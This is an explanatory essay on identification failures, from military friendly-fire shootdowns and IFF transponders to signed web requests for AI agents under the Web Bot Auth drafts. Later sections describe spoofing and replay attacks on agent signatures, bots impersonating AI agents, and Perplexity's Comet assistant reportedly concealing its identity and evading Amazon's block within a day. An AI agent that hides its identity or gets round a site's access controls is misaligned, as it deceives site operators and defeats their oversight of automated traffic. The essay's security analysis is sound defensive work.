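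The fighters and helicopters had come to follow different procedures. Standing orders barred all coalition aircraft from the zone until fighters had searched it, but headquarters had exempted the Black Hawks because they flew to Zakhu so often, and nobody told the fighter pilots. The Black Hawk crews did not know that the zone had its own Mode I code. Other helicopter pilots told GAO that they routinely flew in the zone with the code meant for outside it, and that no one had corrected them.

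The radios also kept the helicopter and fighter pilots from talking to each other. The Black Hawks stayed on the frequency for aircraft traveling to and from the zone, so they could not hear the F-15 pilots discussing them. Switching frequency would not have been enough, because the fighters used radios that hopped between frequencies to defeat jamming and the helicopters could not follow them. The fighter pilots could turn this feature off, and their orders listed the types of aircraft for which they should do so, but the list omitted Black Hawks. Six months earlier, helicopter pilots had complained that fighters kept locking their radar onto them and had asked for a way to talk to the fighters, but they got new radios only after the shootdown.

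The schedule did not help either. The Air Tasking Order, the daily list of flights, included the Black Hawks' call signs and general route but gave their times only as "as required", because Army missions changed at short notice. The one-page summary that pilots strapped to their knees left out helicopters and listed the F-15s as the first aircraft into the zone. The lead F-15 pilot asked for updates twice, once after starting his engines and once just before entering the zone, and both times heard that there were none.

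The task force's commander assumed that every squadron had this information, because he sometimes flew with an F-16 squadron whose pilots did receive the helicopters' schedule. Leveson and colleagues explain that the head of that squadron had made a special effort to get the schedule because his pilots sometimes flew low. The F-15s normally stayed high, so their squadron's leader had not done the same.

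### How far the pilots and controllers were to blame

The Air Force task force came to a narrower conclusion than Leveson. It identified two breakdowns in individual performance: the AWACS crew failed to give the fighters an accurate picture, and the F-15 pilots misidentified their target.

There is plenty of evidence against the pilots. Their orders required them to report any intercept of an unidentified aircraft to the airborne command element, an officer on the AWACS who could call off an attack, but they spoke only to the controllers. About a week earlier, other F-15 pilots had at first ignored that officer's order to break off an intercept, and the director of air operations had responded by telling the F-15 detachment's representative that the officer's word was final. The pilots also had no need to hurry, because the helicopters were slow and posed no threat. The mission director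 told GAO that the fighters could have returned to Turkish airspace, refueled and still caught the helicopters inside the zone. The wingman himself told GAO, "We should have taken another pass". The task force's commander suspected rivalry with F-16 pilots, though that motive is speculation. F-16s were due in the zone 10 to 15 minutes later, and an F-16 had scored the operation's only previous shootdown.

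The AWACS controllers did little better. Two instructors were aboard to help the new crew on its first day, but one was taking a break in the galley and the other had gone to the rest area, where he read and napped.

GAO thought it difficult to say whether a call to the command officer would have saved the helicopters. He had overheard the pilots talking to the controllers but had not intervened, because he did not expect them to act so quickly. When the lead pilot announced he was "engaged", the officer thought the pilot was going down for a closer look. He presumed the Black Hawks had landed, and he testified that he could not read the symbols on his radar screen. A call would at least have gained some time, which was the purpose of the rule.

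Leveson lists many rules that the pilots broke and does not excuse their conduct. Her account is strongest in explaining why they felt sure that no friendly helicopter could be there, and weaker in explaining their haste. Most of the gaps she describes existed before that morning, and the operation had flown more than 50,000 hours without a major accident, so the gaps alone did not cause the shootdown. But her account is the better guide to preventing another one, because punishing the people involved would have left the next crews with the same schedule, radios and unwritten exception.

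The military investigated 14 officers. Only the AWACS supervisor whose screen had shown the H faced a court-martial. He argued that his screen had not identified the helicopters as friendly, and the court acquitted him. The wingman was charged with negligent homicide, but the Air Force dropped the case and reprimanded both pilots. In August 1995, after a congressional hearing, the Air Force chief of staff barred both pilots from flying duties for three years and three of the AWACS officers from controlling aircraft for at least three years.

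### Getting the information to the fighters

Before the pilots fired, the AWACS crew had information showing that the helicopters were friendly. They had heard from the Black Hawks by radio three times and had been receiving their IFF signals again for several minutes. None of this reached the two pilots. An airline could fail in the same way if its telephone staff had confirmed a refund with the customer, but the system judging her assistant's request could not access their notes.

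Many of the corrections dealt with this gap. Commanders began making changes within a day. They put the helicopters' flight times on the Air Tasking Order, tightened the rules for attacking Iraqi helicopters and had white stripes painted on the Black Hawks' rotor blades. The helicopters received radios that could reach the fighters. Helicopter pilots had to use the zone's codes, listen to its common frequency and contact the AWACS at least every twenty minutes while airborne. The Air Force retrained and recertified all its AWACS crews by mid-October. The task force also got the F-15 staff pilot its commander had requested several times before the shootdown.

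Commanders also required a successful Mode IV check, confirmed aloud, before any aircraft entered the zone. The check would catch a transponder that was already broken or held the wrong codes, but not one that failed later in the flight.

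## The Tornado and Super Hornet shootdowns: failed equipment that went unnoticed

A check before take-off also failed to protect a Royal Air Force Tornado nine years later. On March 22, 2003, early in the Iraq war, ground crew in Kuwait tested the aircraft's Mode 4 transponder before the engines started, and it worked. As the Tornado returned from its mission over Iraq, a US Army Patriot missile battery challenged it, got no reply and shot it down, killing both crew members. In December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg, whose own IFF equipment was malfunctioning, fired on two US Navy fighters and destroyed one. Neither the Tornado's crew nor the sailors at the cruiser's screens knew that their equipment had failed.

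### The Tornado and the Patriot battery

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarizes the findings of an RAF board of inquiry, which had the wreckage, the flight data recorder and statements from British and American witnesses. The Tornado was the second of a pair returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait. It had just begun its descent and was at 17,938 feet when the missile struck.

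The Patriot crew were watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles. Their computer classified tracks by flight profile and other characteristics, including the lack of an IFF reply. The descending Tornado met its criteria for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar transmitters, and the screen showed one heading straight for the battery. The crew had about a minute to decide. The aircraft did not answer an IFF interrogation, and they fired in self-defense, as their rules of engagement allowed.

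The board could not be certain why the transponder was silent. It ruled out external damage and concluded that the navigator had not switched the set off, either by accident or on purpose. The most likely explanation was a failed power supply, and investigators found that some power failures might not show up in the cockpit. The crew had noted on the way home that the IFF switches were in the right positions, but switch positions don't show whether the set has power.

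It is also unclear when the transponder failed. The board found no firm evidence that ZG710 had answered any interrogation during the mission. An RAF ground unit that regularly tested departing aircraft had logged no fault, which suggests that the transponder was working at take-off, but only if the unit tested this aircraft. The RAF had procedures for returning without IFF, though the board considered the instructions to aircrew misleading. Even clear instructions would not have helped a crew that did not know of the fault.

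The battery's Mode 4 interrogator worked throughout, but nobody had loaded the codes for Mode 1, the unencrypted mode that all coalition aircraft used. The battery's communications equipment was still in transit from the United States, so it could reach battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighboring battery. The board believed that the limited communications might have contributed to the difficulty in getting the codes. It also thought that a crew with a fuller picture of the airspace would have been more likely to recognize ZG710 as a friendly aircraft whose IFF was not working.

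Of these two gaps, the missing picture probably mattered more, because information from headquarters did not depend on the Tornado's transponder. The board counted the missing codes as a contributory factor, but they could have helped only if the Tornado could still answer in Mode 1, and a transponder without power cannot answer in any mode. Missing codes do the most damage when the other party's equipment works. For example, an airline with an outdated list of public keys would reject correctly signed requests from an honest assistant.

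The board also criticized the Patriot's criteria for recognizing anti-radiation missiles, which were very broad because they covered the many types available worldwide. It wanted much tighter criteria based on the known threat from Iraq. The lack of a reply may also have counted twice, since it was already one of the computer's criteria and a crew who then saw that the track had not answered could easily take this as separate confirmation.

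The Army trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The training focused on generic threats and neglected false alarms. If this crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But if the Tornado had really been a missile, waiting could have been fatal, so the crew's decision seems easier to defend than the criteria behind it.

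The head of RAF Strike Command, who reviewed the findings, also recommended that every aircraft complete a challenge and reply with a control authority after take-off, and that the Tornado's cockpit warning come on for every type of IFF failure. The check after take-off tests the whole exchange, including the codes and equipment outside the aircraft, but it happens only once, so it would miss a later failure. The warning could show later failures, but only in the aircraft's own equipment. Neither remedy would have alerted ZG710's crew that a battery on their route had no Mode 1 codes.

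### How much a missing reply proves

A missing reply is stronger evidence when friendly aircraft rarely fail to answer. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a battery follows 1,000 tracks in the course of a campaign. Twenty are hostile and never answer. The other 980 are friendly, and 2% of them, or about 20, fail to answer because of a broken set or a wrong code. The battery then sees about 40 silent tracks, and only half of them are hostile. In general, with H hostile tracks, F friendly tracks and a share s of the friendly ones silent:

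```
chance that a silent track is hostile = H / (H + F × s)
                                      = 20 / (20 + 980 × 0.02)
                                      = 0.505
```

A track's silence raises the chance that it is hostile from 2% to about 50%. A crew might wrongly put the chance at 98% because 98% of friendly aircraft answer. That confuses the share of friendly aircraft that are silent with the share of silent aircraft that are friendly.

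The result is very sensitive to the failure rate. The table changes only that number:

| Friendly aircraft that fail to answer | Silent friendly tracks | Chance that a silent track is hostile |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | about 2 | 91% |
| 2% | about 20 | 51% |
| 10% | 98 | 17% |
| 100% | 980 | 2% |

The last row describes a battery whose own interrogator has failed. No track then appears to reply, so the chance stays at 2%, where it was before the crew asked. A crew who believe their interrogator works will read the blank screen as if one of the upper rows applied.

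A second way of identifying friendly aircraft can help a great deal if it fails independently of the first. If it also fails 2% of the time, on average fewer than one of the 980 friendly aircraft will be silent on both, and a track that is silent on both is about 98% likely to be hostile. But if both depend on one power supply and fail only when it does, the second silence adds no information, and the chance stays at about half.

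### USS Gettysburg and the Super Hornets

The cruiser Gettysburg was in charge of air defense for the ships around the carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea, where the Houthis, an Iran-backed movement in Yemen, had been attacking Navy ships. On December 21, 2024, the carrier group launched its first strikes on Houthi targets, and the Houthis responded with drones and missiles earlier than the cruiser's crew expected. At about 11:25 p.m. Greenwich time, already December 22 in the Red Sea, the crew fired at an F/A-18F Super Hornet that was approaching the carrier to land, and within about a minute they fired at another. They had mistaken both for anti-ship cruise missiles.

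The two people in the first jet saw the missile change course toward them and ejected before it hit. In the second, the pilot lit the afterburners, and the missile passed one or two plane lengths behind, according to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, which draws on the investigation the Navy released in December 2025. The cruiser had also targeted a third Super Hornet but did not fire at it.

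The ship had two main ways to recognize the jets, IFF and Link 16, and both had been unreliable for weeks. Sailors told the investigators that IFF intermittently left old replies on the display, failed to show Mode 5 replies, and failed to match replies with tracks from a network that pools radar data. Link 16 is a data network that aircraft also use to report their own position and identity. Air Force Times reports that it went down that evening from about 6 p.m. until just after 9 p.m. It was back more than two hours before the cruiser fired, so the outage alone cannot explain the mistake, but the investigators listed a problem with Link 16's position reports among the ship's defects.

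People aboard knew that the IFF often failed, but The Washington Times (2025) reports that the operators on duty when the ship fired had taken over while the jets were returning and did not know it was malfunctioning then. The investigators wrote of an "expectation and false belief" that both IFF and Link 16 were working properly. In 1994, the AWACS crew had information that never reached the fighter pilots. On the Gettysburg, information about the condition of the equipment did not pass from one shift to the next in the same room.

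The crew were wrong about two numbers in the calculation above. They assumed that friendly aircraft would rarely be silent, but the ship's own faults could make any of them appear so. They also believed that all the friendly aircraft had already landed, which would make F zero and mean that every silent track must be hostile, however often the IFF failed.

The second belief developed separately. The Gettysburg had not taken part in planning the strikes, and its watch team did not understand when or how the aircraft would return. That night, commanders reassigned some of the strike jets to defend against the incoming drones and missiles, which surprised the cruiser's captain. Some radio messages to and from the returning aircraft were not acknowledged. The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025) adds that the cruiser had operated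 with the strike group on only seven of the previous 45 days, and that a shortage of supply tankers had cut a planned ten-day joint exercise to two days.

The ship's radar might have helped the crew notice that these "missiles" were flying like aircraft coming in to land. But the cruiser had reduced its radar coverage so that a helicopter could land, and restored the coverage only shortly before firing. An E-2D Hawkeye radar aircraft overhead was also having trouble with its radar.

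The strike group's lawyer was the first on its staff to notice that something was wrong, seeing at 11:25 that a supposed missile now had a blue symbol, which marks a friendly track. Then a voice on the radio said, "Stop shooting at us." Word of a possible mistake spread, but for almost five minutes the battle watch captain, an officer responsible for monitoring the fight, gave no order to hold or cease fire. The two launches were so close together that even a quick order might not have prevented the second, but it could have protected the third jet, which the cruiser was also tracking as a target. The investigators also faulted the strike group's admiral for not stopping the second shot, according to Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* (2025).

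Accounts differ on how much the equipment mattered. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) attributes the shootdown to too little joint training, a lack of "forceful backup" (sailors speaking up when they see a mistake) on the cruiser, and poor cohesion in the strike group. It mentions no faulty equipment. The Aviationist writes that no mechanical failures contributed, but the same article lists the IFF malfunction among the reasons the jets appeared as unknown contacts.

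The Navy's own spending makes the stronger claim hard to accept. After the incident it put more than $55 million into correcting faults in Aegis. A Navy officer told reporters that the problem between Aegis and IFF was not limited to cruisers but ran "across the board". (It is not clear whether the Gettysburg's faults were related to those in the Navy's 2011 test of Mode 5 with Aegis.)

The failed equipment explains why the crew saw the jets as unknown, but not why they took unknown tracks for missiles. The investigators found that sailors across the strike group had enough information and time to prevent the shootdown, and they judged the captain's decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent". This seems fair, as long as it isn't used as a reason to neglect the software. A more careful captain would have questioned the tracks, but an on-screen warning that the IFF was not working would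 have made that easier.

"Unknown" can mean either that an aircraft did not answer or that the ship could not query it properly. An aircraft that does not answer deserves more suspicion, but if the ship's own check has failed, the crew should distrust the screen and look for other evidence. A website that checks AI agents needs the same distinction in its records. If its signature-checking service goes down, the site should record an honest agent's request as unchecked rather than as lacking a valid credential.

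### Three F-15Es over Kuwait

On March 2, 2026, Kuwait's defense ministry was the first to report the loss of American aircraft there (Jennings, *Iran conflict 2026*, 2026). Later that day, CENTCOM, which commands US forces in the Middle East, stated in *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) that Kuwaiti air defenses had mistakenly shot down three US F-15E fighters during Iranian attacks with aircraft, ballistic missiles and drones. All six crew members ejected safely. Kuwait acknowledged the incident. CENTCOM announced an investigation into the cause but did not say what kind of weapon had hit the jets.

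The Wall Street Journal, citing three people familiar with initial reports, reported that a single Kuwaiti F/A-18 had shot down all three aircraft with three missiles. TWZ, which relayed the story in March 2026, could not independently confirm it but thought the damage to one of the jets was consistent with it. The report does not necessarily contradict CENTCOM, because "air defenses" can include fighters. A video that appeared a few days later seems to show a close-range fight, but nobody has confirmed that it is authentic.

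If the press reports are right, a failed IFF exchange would explain only part of what happened. The Aviationist's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Allegedly Involved in F-15E Friendly Fire Incident* (2026) suggests wrong codes or a malfunction as a possible first cause, but notes that standard procedure in Western air forces requires pilots to identify an aircraft by eye when other methods fail. A former F/A-18 pilot interviewed in Newdick's *Kuwaiti F/A-18’s Triple Friendly Fire Shootdown Gets Stranger By The Day* (2026) could imagine one accidental launch but not three. He thought a ground controller might have directed the pilot to the wrong aircraft and the pilot then saw what he expected to see, but he considered even this barely plausible.

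Neither government appears to have published a finding on the cause. In September, Valduga wrote in *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo* (2026) that public information still did not fully explain the misidentification. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* (2026), updated on October 5, cites only CENTCOM's March report for the three losses and gives no cause. It is therefore not known whether the F-15Es' transponders failed, whether the Kuwaitis had the right codes, or whether anyone interrogated the jets.

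In another case, on December 4, 2026, the pilot of a US F-16 ejected near the Strait of Hormuz after Iranian drone and missile launches. Slayton (2026) reports in *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after ‘incorrect targeting’* that CENTCOM, in its preliminary assessment, blamed "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft". It is unclear whether anything hit the F-16 before the pilot ejected, and the full investigation is ongoing.

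## Signed web requests: showing who runs an agent

Many AI agents that visit websites give only a name, whereas a military transponder uses a secret key to answer a challenge. In one week of October 2026, an online marketplace received 414,210 visits from software using the name of a popular consumer AI agent. Every visit went to the sign-in page and ended in an error. Pogorelec (2026) explains in *Bots pose as AI agents, AI agents pose as humans* that attackers were using the name as cover while they tried stolen usernames and passwords in bulk. The fake agent made about one and a half times as many visits as all the genuine agents counted across five industries that week.

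The count comes from Cequence, a security firm that sells defenses against such traffic and benefits if the threat looks large. Pogorelec does not name the marketplace or the agent, so the count is hard to check.

Cequence also found a genuine agent that looked like a person. The day after a large consumer platform launched a personal agent in September, a new stream of automated traffic appeared on a telecom carrier's websites. Within three weeks it grew from about 100 requests a day to between 19,000 and 32,000. The software signed in to accounts, reviewed bills and put devices in shopping carts, and it identified itself as a normal desktop browser. The release of a new browser version exposed it. The carrier's customers took about two weeks to adopt the new version, but about 98% of this traffic switched within 48 hours, as if one operator had updated all the browsers together. The traffic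 seemed harmless, and the carrier let it continue while monitoring it.

Signed requests can help with the marketplace's problem, because a stranger cannot sign with the real agent's key. They help the telecom carrier much less, because its visitor never claimed to be an agent.

### Why a name or an internet address is weak evidence

A program that requests a web page normally sends a user-agent string, a line of text that names the software. The sender writes this line, so an impostor can simply enter another program's name. Honest agents may also give a browser's name, because many of them run on Chromium, the open-source browser on which Google builds Chrome, and some websites display properly only for browsers they recognize.

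An internet address is harder to fake, but it often identifies the wrong party. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) describes how an agent's operator typically rents servers from a cloud company. The cloud company owns and publishes the addresses, and the operator republishes some of them as its own, with little to tie the two lists together. Dedicated addresses are expensive and may come with a bad reputation from a previous user.

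The operator could instead agree on a password with each website. That works with a few business partners, but not when an agent may visit any site on the internet. Any site that stored the password could also leak it.

### How an agent signs a request

Meunier works at Cloudflare, which carries and filters traffic for many websites, and Major works at Google. Their document is part of Web Bot Auth, an effort at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) to let automated visitors identify themselves with digital signatures. It builds on an existing standard, HTTP Message Signatures (RFC 9421), which defines how to sign selected parts of a web request. For the airline's customer and her assistant, it would work like this:

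1. The travel app's company creates a pair of keys. It keeps the private key and publishes the public key in a directory at a standard location on its own website.
2. The assistant prepares its request, signs parts of it with the private key, and adds the address of the directory.
3. The airline fetches the directory, unless it already has a recent copy, and picks out the right public key.
4. The airline reconstructs the signed text from the request it received and checks the signature against it.
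5. The airline checks that the time window is still open and that the signed destination is its own website.
6. The airline applies its own rules for this operator, which might mean accepting the request, limiting how many it can send, or refusing it.

A shortened request to cancel a booking might look like this:

```
POST /bookings/K7Q2ZX/cancel HTTP/1.1
Host: airline.example
Signature-Agent: sig1="https://travelapp.example"
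Signature-Input: sig1=("@method" "@authority" "@path"
                 "signature-agent";key="sig1");
                 created=1796472000;
                 expires=1796472060;
                 keyid="NFcWBst6...";
                 tag="web-bot-auth"
Signature: sig1=:YWdlbnQt...:

{"refund_to": "card ending 4471"}
```

| Part of the request | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `POST` and `Host` lines | Cancel booking K7Q2ZX at airline.example |
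| `Signature-Agent` | The website where the operator publishes its keys |
| List in parentheses | What the signature covers: the method (POST), the destination, the path and the operator's address |
| `created`, `expires` | A window of 60 seconds, counted in seconds since the start of 1970 |
| `keyid` | A fingerprint of the public key that the airline should use |
| `tag` | The signature follows the Web Bot Auth rules |
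| `Signature` | The signature itself |
| Last line | The body of the request, which this signature does not cover |

The assistant does not sign the request exactly as it appears above. It signs a list of the covered parts and their values, which the airline can rebuild for itself:

```
"@method": POST
"@authority": airline.example
"@path": /bookings/K7Q2ZX/cancel
"signature-agent";key="sig1": "https://travelapp.example"
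"@signature-params": (the list, times, keyid and tag above)
```

If anyone changes the booking code in the path, the airline's list no longer matches the assistant's and the check fails. The signed text also names the site the request is meant for, so if the assistant visits a dishonest travel shop, the shop cannot forward the assistant's signed request to the airline.

But someone who can alter the request could change the card that receives the refund, and the signature would still be valid. Encryption protects the request from most outsiders, but many websites sit behind another company's servers, which decrypt the traffic before passing it on. To protect the card number, the assistant also has to add a fingerprint of the body, called a content digest, and sign it. Meunier and Major leave this optional. Most automated requests only fetch pages and have no body, and computing the digest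 would force agents to hold back data they could otherwise send immediately. Omitting the digest is reasonable for a program that reads web pages, but an airline should require it before moving money.

### Copied requests, stolen keys and failed lookups

The rules also allow a much weaker signature than the one above, covering only the destination and the operator's address. Anyone who sees such a request can reuse its signature at the same website, for any page and any action, until it expires. Meunier and Major recommend that signatures expire within 24 hours. At that limit, a thief who copied the signature from a fare search at noon could use it to cancel bookings until noon the next day, if the airline required nothing else.

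A website can also refuse a request and ask the agent to sign again with a one-time value that the website chooses, which turns the exchange into challenge-response. To catch replays, the website has to keep a record, across all of its servers, of the values it has already seen.

Stolen keys are harder to deal with, because the protocol gives the operator no way to revoke them or warn websites about them. The operator can remove a stolen key from its directory, but websites keep copies of the directory to save time. In Meunier and Major's example, a copy stays valid for a day. If an airline fetched the directory at 8:59 one morning and the operator deleted a stolen key at 9:00, the airline could keep accepting the thief's signatures until 8:59 the next morning.

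A careless website can also credit a valid signature to the wrong company. Suppose a criminal publishes a key on his own website and sends the airline a signed request, so that the airline saves the key. He then sends a second request, signed with the same key, but gives travelapp.example as his address. If the airline looks up keys only by fingerprint, it will find the criminal's key, confirm the signature and record the travel app as the sender. The travel app's company could not detect this, since the airline never contacted its directory. Websites must store each key with the address where it was published, and check both against each request.

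Meunier and Major want websites to record each signature as valid, invalid or unchecked. If the directory is down and the airline's lookup fails, the signature counts as unchecked, and the airline should keep any keys it has already saved. If it deleted them, one company's outage would make all of that company's agents unrecognizable at once.

Meunier and Major point out that a website can learn nothing from a missing signature alone, because most web requests have none. A missing signature becomes informative when the sender claims a name whose owner is known to sign every request, just as a transponder's silence is informative when the genuine party almost always answers. If the genuine agent in Cequence's marketplace case had always signed its requests, the marketplace could have rejected all 414,210 visits for lacking a signature.

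### An unfinished standard already in use

Meunier (2025) announced the first two drafts to the IETF's web protocol group on May 14, 2025. The IETF later set up a working group, which published the current version on September 1, 2026. This version is still a draft and will expire in March 2027 unless the group replaces or approves it. According to *web-bot-auth*, a personal blog article, the group had planned to submit its main specifications for final review by April 30, 2026.

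The same article reports that Cloudflare already checks these signatures for the websites it protects. Cloudflare accepts only one type of signature and recommends that each be valid for about a minute. It does not check one-time values, so a copied request could still work within that minute. *Know Your Agent* (Loosemore, 2026), a briefing for public services and businesses, reports that some agents running in the cloud now sign their traffic. Others work inside the customer's own browser or phone, where a website may be unable to tell them from the customer.

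### Who vouches for the key

When the airline fetches the travel app's directory, the encrypted connection confirms that the directory came from travelapp.example. The owner of that domain therefore vouches for the key, but the scheme doesn't verify who the owner is. A fraudster can register travelapp-refunds.example, publish a key there and sign every request correctly. A valid signature shows only that someone with a key published at that address signed the message. Meunier and Major acknowledge that it "says nothing about who operates the Agent".

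That is enough if the airline already knows the domain. If it doesn't, the signature still lets it recognize the visitor next time and build a record of how that visitor behaves. But an operator with a bad record can start again with a new domain.

A related draft, IETF's *Registry and Signature Agent card* (2026), would give websites more information about agents. Each operator would publish a card listing its identity, its agent's purpose, the expected request rate and its keys. Operators fill in their own cards, so a fraudster can write a convincing one. The airline can still check some entries against the agent's behavior. If a card lists ten requests a minute and the agent sends a thousand, the airline can tell that the entry is wrong without knowing who runs the agent. The draft's official registry would standardize the card's fields but would not vet the agents. Separate lists could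 point websites to the directories of known agents, but websites would then be relying on whoever compiled the list to vouch for those agents.

In *IDs for AI Systems*, Chan and colleagues had proposed giving each running instance, such as a single chat session, its own identifier, with attached information that others might need, such as safety certifications or whom to contact after an incident. Web Bot Auth usually identifies only the operator, whose key thousands of instances can share. If an assistant cancels the wrong booking, the airline can tell from the signature which operator to complain to. An instance identifier would help the operator find the session responsible.

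Organizational identifiers could deal with the fraudster's new domain. *Agents are going rogue* (McConvey, 2026) lists GLEIF among the organizations working on verifiable trust for agents. GLEIF oversees the legal entity identifier, a 20-character code that financial firms use to identify the companies they trade with. If a signing key were tied to such a code, the airline would know which registered company to hold responsible. This would help with refunds and other payments, where the airline may need to recover money. It would not help when a private individual runs an agent at home, and a registered company can still be dishonest.

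### Why an operator might not sign

Accountability reduces privacy, more so for individuals than for customers of large companies. A large company's signature identifies the company but hides each customer among millions of others. Someone who runs a personal agent under a personal domain would reveal that domain to every website the agent visits. Meunier and Major advise against keys that identify individuals and suggest changing keys regularly. But changing the key does not hide the person, because the directory's address stays the same, and the protocol relies on that address to recognize a returning visitor. Meunier and Major say that an agent meant to stay anonymous should not use the protocol.

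Small operators can, by design, publish a key without anyone's permission, but the protocol does not define how an unknown operator earns trust. Few websites have the staff to judge thousands of unfamiliar domains, so many will probably rely on the network that filters their traffic. A handful of networks could then decide which agents reach much of the web. This danger is not new, since these networks already block automated traffic. A signature does give an honest newcomer a stable name on which to build a reputation, but whether that helps depends on how the networks treat valid signatures from unknown operators.

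The most basic difficulty is that signing has to benefit the operator. If a website gives signed agents faster service or fewer puzzles, an honest operator has a reason to sign. If the website blocks every agent that identifies itself, the operator does better by leaving its agent unidentified. The telecom carrier's visitor, for example, presented itself as a browser and kept its access.

### Amazon v. Perplexity

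Perplexity, an AI search company, was in this position with Amazon. Its Comet browser includes an assistant that can shop for the user. The assistant sends screenshots of the user's browser to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating the page. The browser on the user's computer then communicates with Amazon. *Tool or Intruder* (2026), a summary of the case by the law firm Ropes & Gray, recounts that Amazon told Perplexity before Comet's release that Perplexity's AI products were not welcome in the store. Perplexity declined to use a user-agent string that would have let Amazon recognize the assistant and block it.

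According to Amazon's complaint, as described in PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*, Amazon put up a technical barrier on August 19, 2025, and within 24 hours Perplexity released a version of Comet that evaded it. In a letter of October 31, Amazon (2025) accused Perplexity of deliberately avoiding identification and interfering with Amazon's efforts to manage security risks. It also objected that Perplexity's terms gave Perplexity broad rights to collect passwords and payment details. Amazon sued in November under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, and a similar California law.

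Amazon argued that the customer's permission was not enough, and it had a strong precedent in *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, a 2016 decision of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) explains that under this decision a platform may revoke a third party's access even if users willingly shared their passwords. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) reports that the district court agreed with Amazon and issued a preliminary injunction against Perplexity on March 9, 2026. The appeals court suspended the order eight days later while it considered the case.

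Perplexity replied that only Comet's users had accessed Amazon's servers. In its April 1 brief, summarized in PPC Land's *Perplexity fights back* (2026), it argued that the injunction would let platforms use criminal law to block competing technology that their users had chosen to install. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, and Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, were among those that filed a brief supporting Perplexity.

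On August 4, 2026, the Ninth Circuit sided with Perplexity and lifted the injunction. The law punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer without authorization, and the judges held that the word refers to a person. They considered the assistant a tool, and they treated the user as the person who accessed Amazon because the user's browser contacted Amazon, rather than Perplexity's servers. The court also worried that Amazon's reading could expose ordinary users to criminal liability for browsing with an AI assistant.

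The judges did not decide whether an agent must declare itself. They wrote, "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI" (quoted in McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). The outcome might differ for an agent that contacts a store directly from its operator's servers, as many cloud agents do. Amazon can still restrict access through its terms of service.

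Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider, but on September 10 the court left the decision in place, in what appears to be the latest ruling (*Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, MediaPost, 2026). The case continues in the district court, where Amazon filed an amended complaint on September 21. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon now relies on contract law and accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that its own servers contradicted. The accusation could matter a great deal because the August decision depended on how Comet's software and servers worked.

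A contract claim may also succeed where the hacking claim failed. hiQ Labs, which copied public LinkedIn profiles, won a similar argument about the hacking law in the Ninth Circuit in 2022. The district court then found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement, and the case ended with $500,000 in damages and a permanent injunction against hiQ.

### Whether agents should have to declare themselves

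Amazon has had disputes over shopping agents with both Perplexity and Meta. On September 20 it began blocking Muse, Meta's new AI assistant, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from the product. Amazon complained that Muse did not identify itself while browsing and seemed to store customers' passwords. Meta had said at Muse's launch that it could not see users' passwords, which go into secure storage. An Amazon spokesperson told Bloomberg that shopping agents should "operate openly" and respect a store's decision about whether to participate.

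That statement contains two demands, that the operator disclose its agent and that it withdraw the agent if the store objects. Security is a good reason for disclosure, because a store that knows which visits come from an agent can watch for the mistakes and attacks agents are prone to, and can contact the operator when something goes wrong. Security is a weaker reason to refuse every outside agent, and Amazon also has commercial reasons to refuse them. It complains that agents bypass its personalized shopping pages. *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping* (Bishop, 2026) describes the block as part of a larger fight over who controls the customer relationship when agents do the buying.

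Perplexity has the better argument about choice. Customers may generally use whatever browser they like, and it is not obvious why a store should be able to veto one that also clicks for them. But a right to choose a tool does not imply a right to conceal it. Concealment is attractive because stores would almost certainly ban the agents they could identify. If a rule required disclosure but left stores free to ban any agent, each store would in practice choose its customers' assistants. Limiting bans as well, for example to agents that had caused some harm, would give honest operators much less reason to hide. No court has yet had to consider such a compromise.

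Contract law has its own drawbacks. The law professor Eric Goldman, commenting below McCarthy's article, warns that people could accidentally incur serious liability if every website set its own conditions for entry. He also acknowledges that Amazon stated its wishes clearly and that websites need the power to exclude hostile visitors, though he says they tend to claim more of it than they need. If the user is the one who accesses the site, the store may sue the user.

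Even a legal duty to declare would be hard to enforce with signatures in a product like Comet. A cloud agent can sign requests on its operator's servers, where the private key is reasonably safe. Comet sends requests from the user's own computer, a design that helped Perplexity in court but makes a trustworthy signature harder to produce. If Perplexity put the same private key in every copy of the browser, someone would soon extract it and use it to impersonate Comet. Perplexity could instead give each copy its own key or sign requests remotely, but it would then need a way to tell genuine copies from modified ones.

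### Protecting a website from agents it cannot recognize

Loosemore advises organizations to prepare for agents that declare themselves and for agents that don't. For agents that arrive through a dedicated channel, his rule is "No signature, no entry". The rule doesn't affect software that uses the customer's ordinary login, so he also recommends safeguards for individual actions, such as a spending cap, a fresh confirmation from the customer, a receipt and a way to undo mistakes. He considers a valid login evidence that someone controls the account, but not proof that a human took the action.

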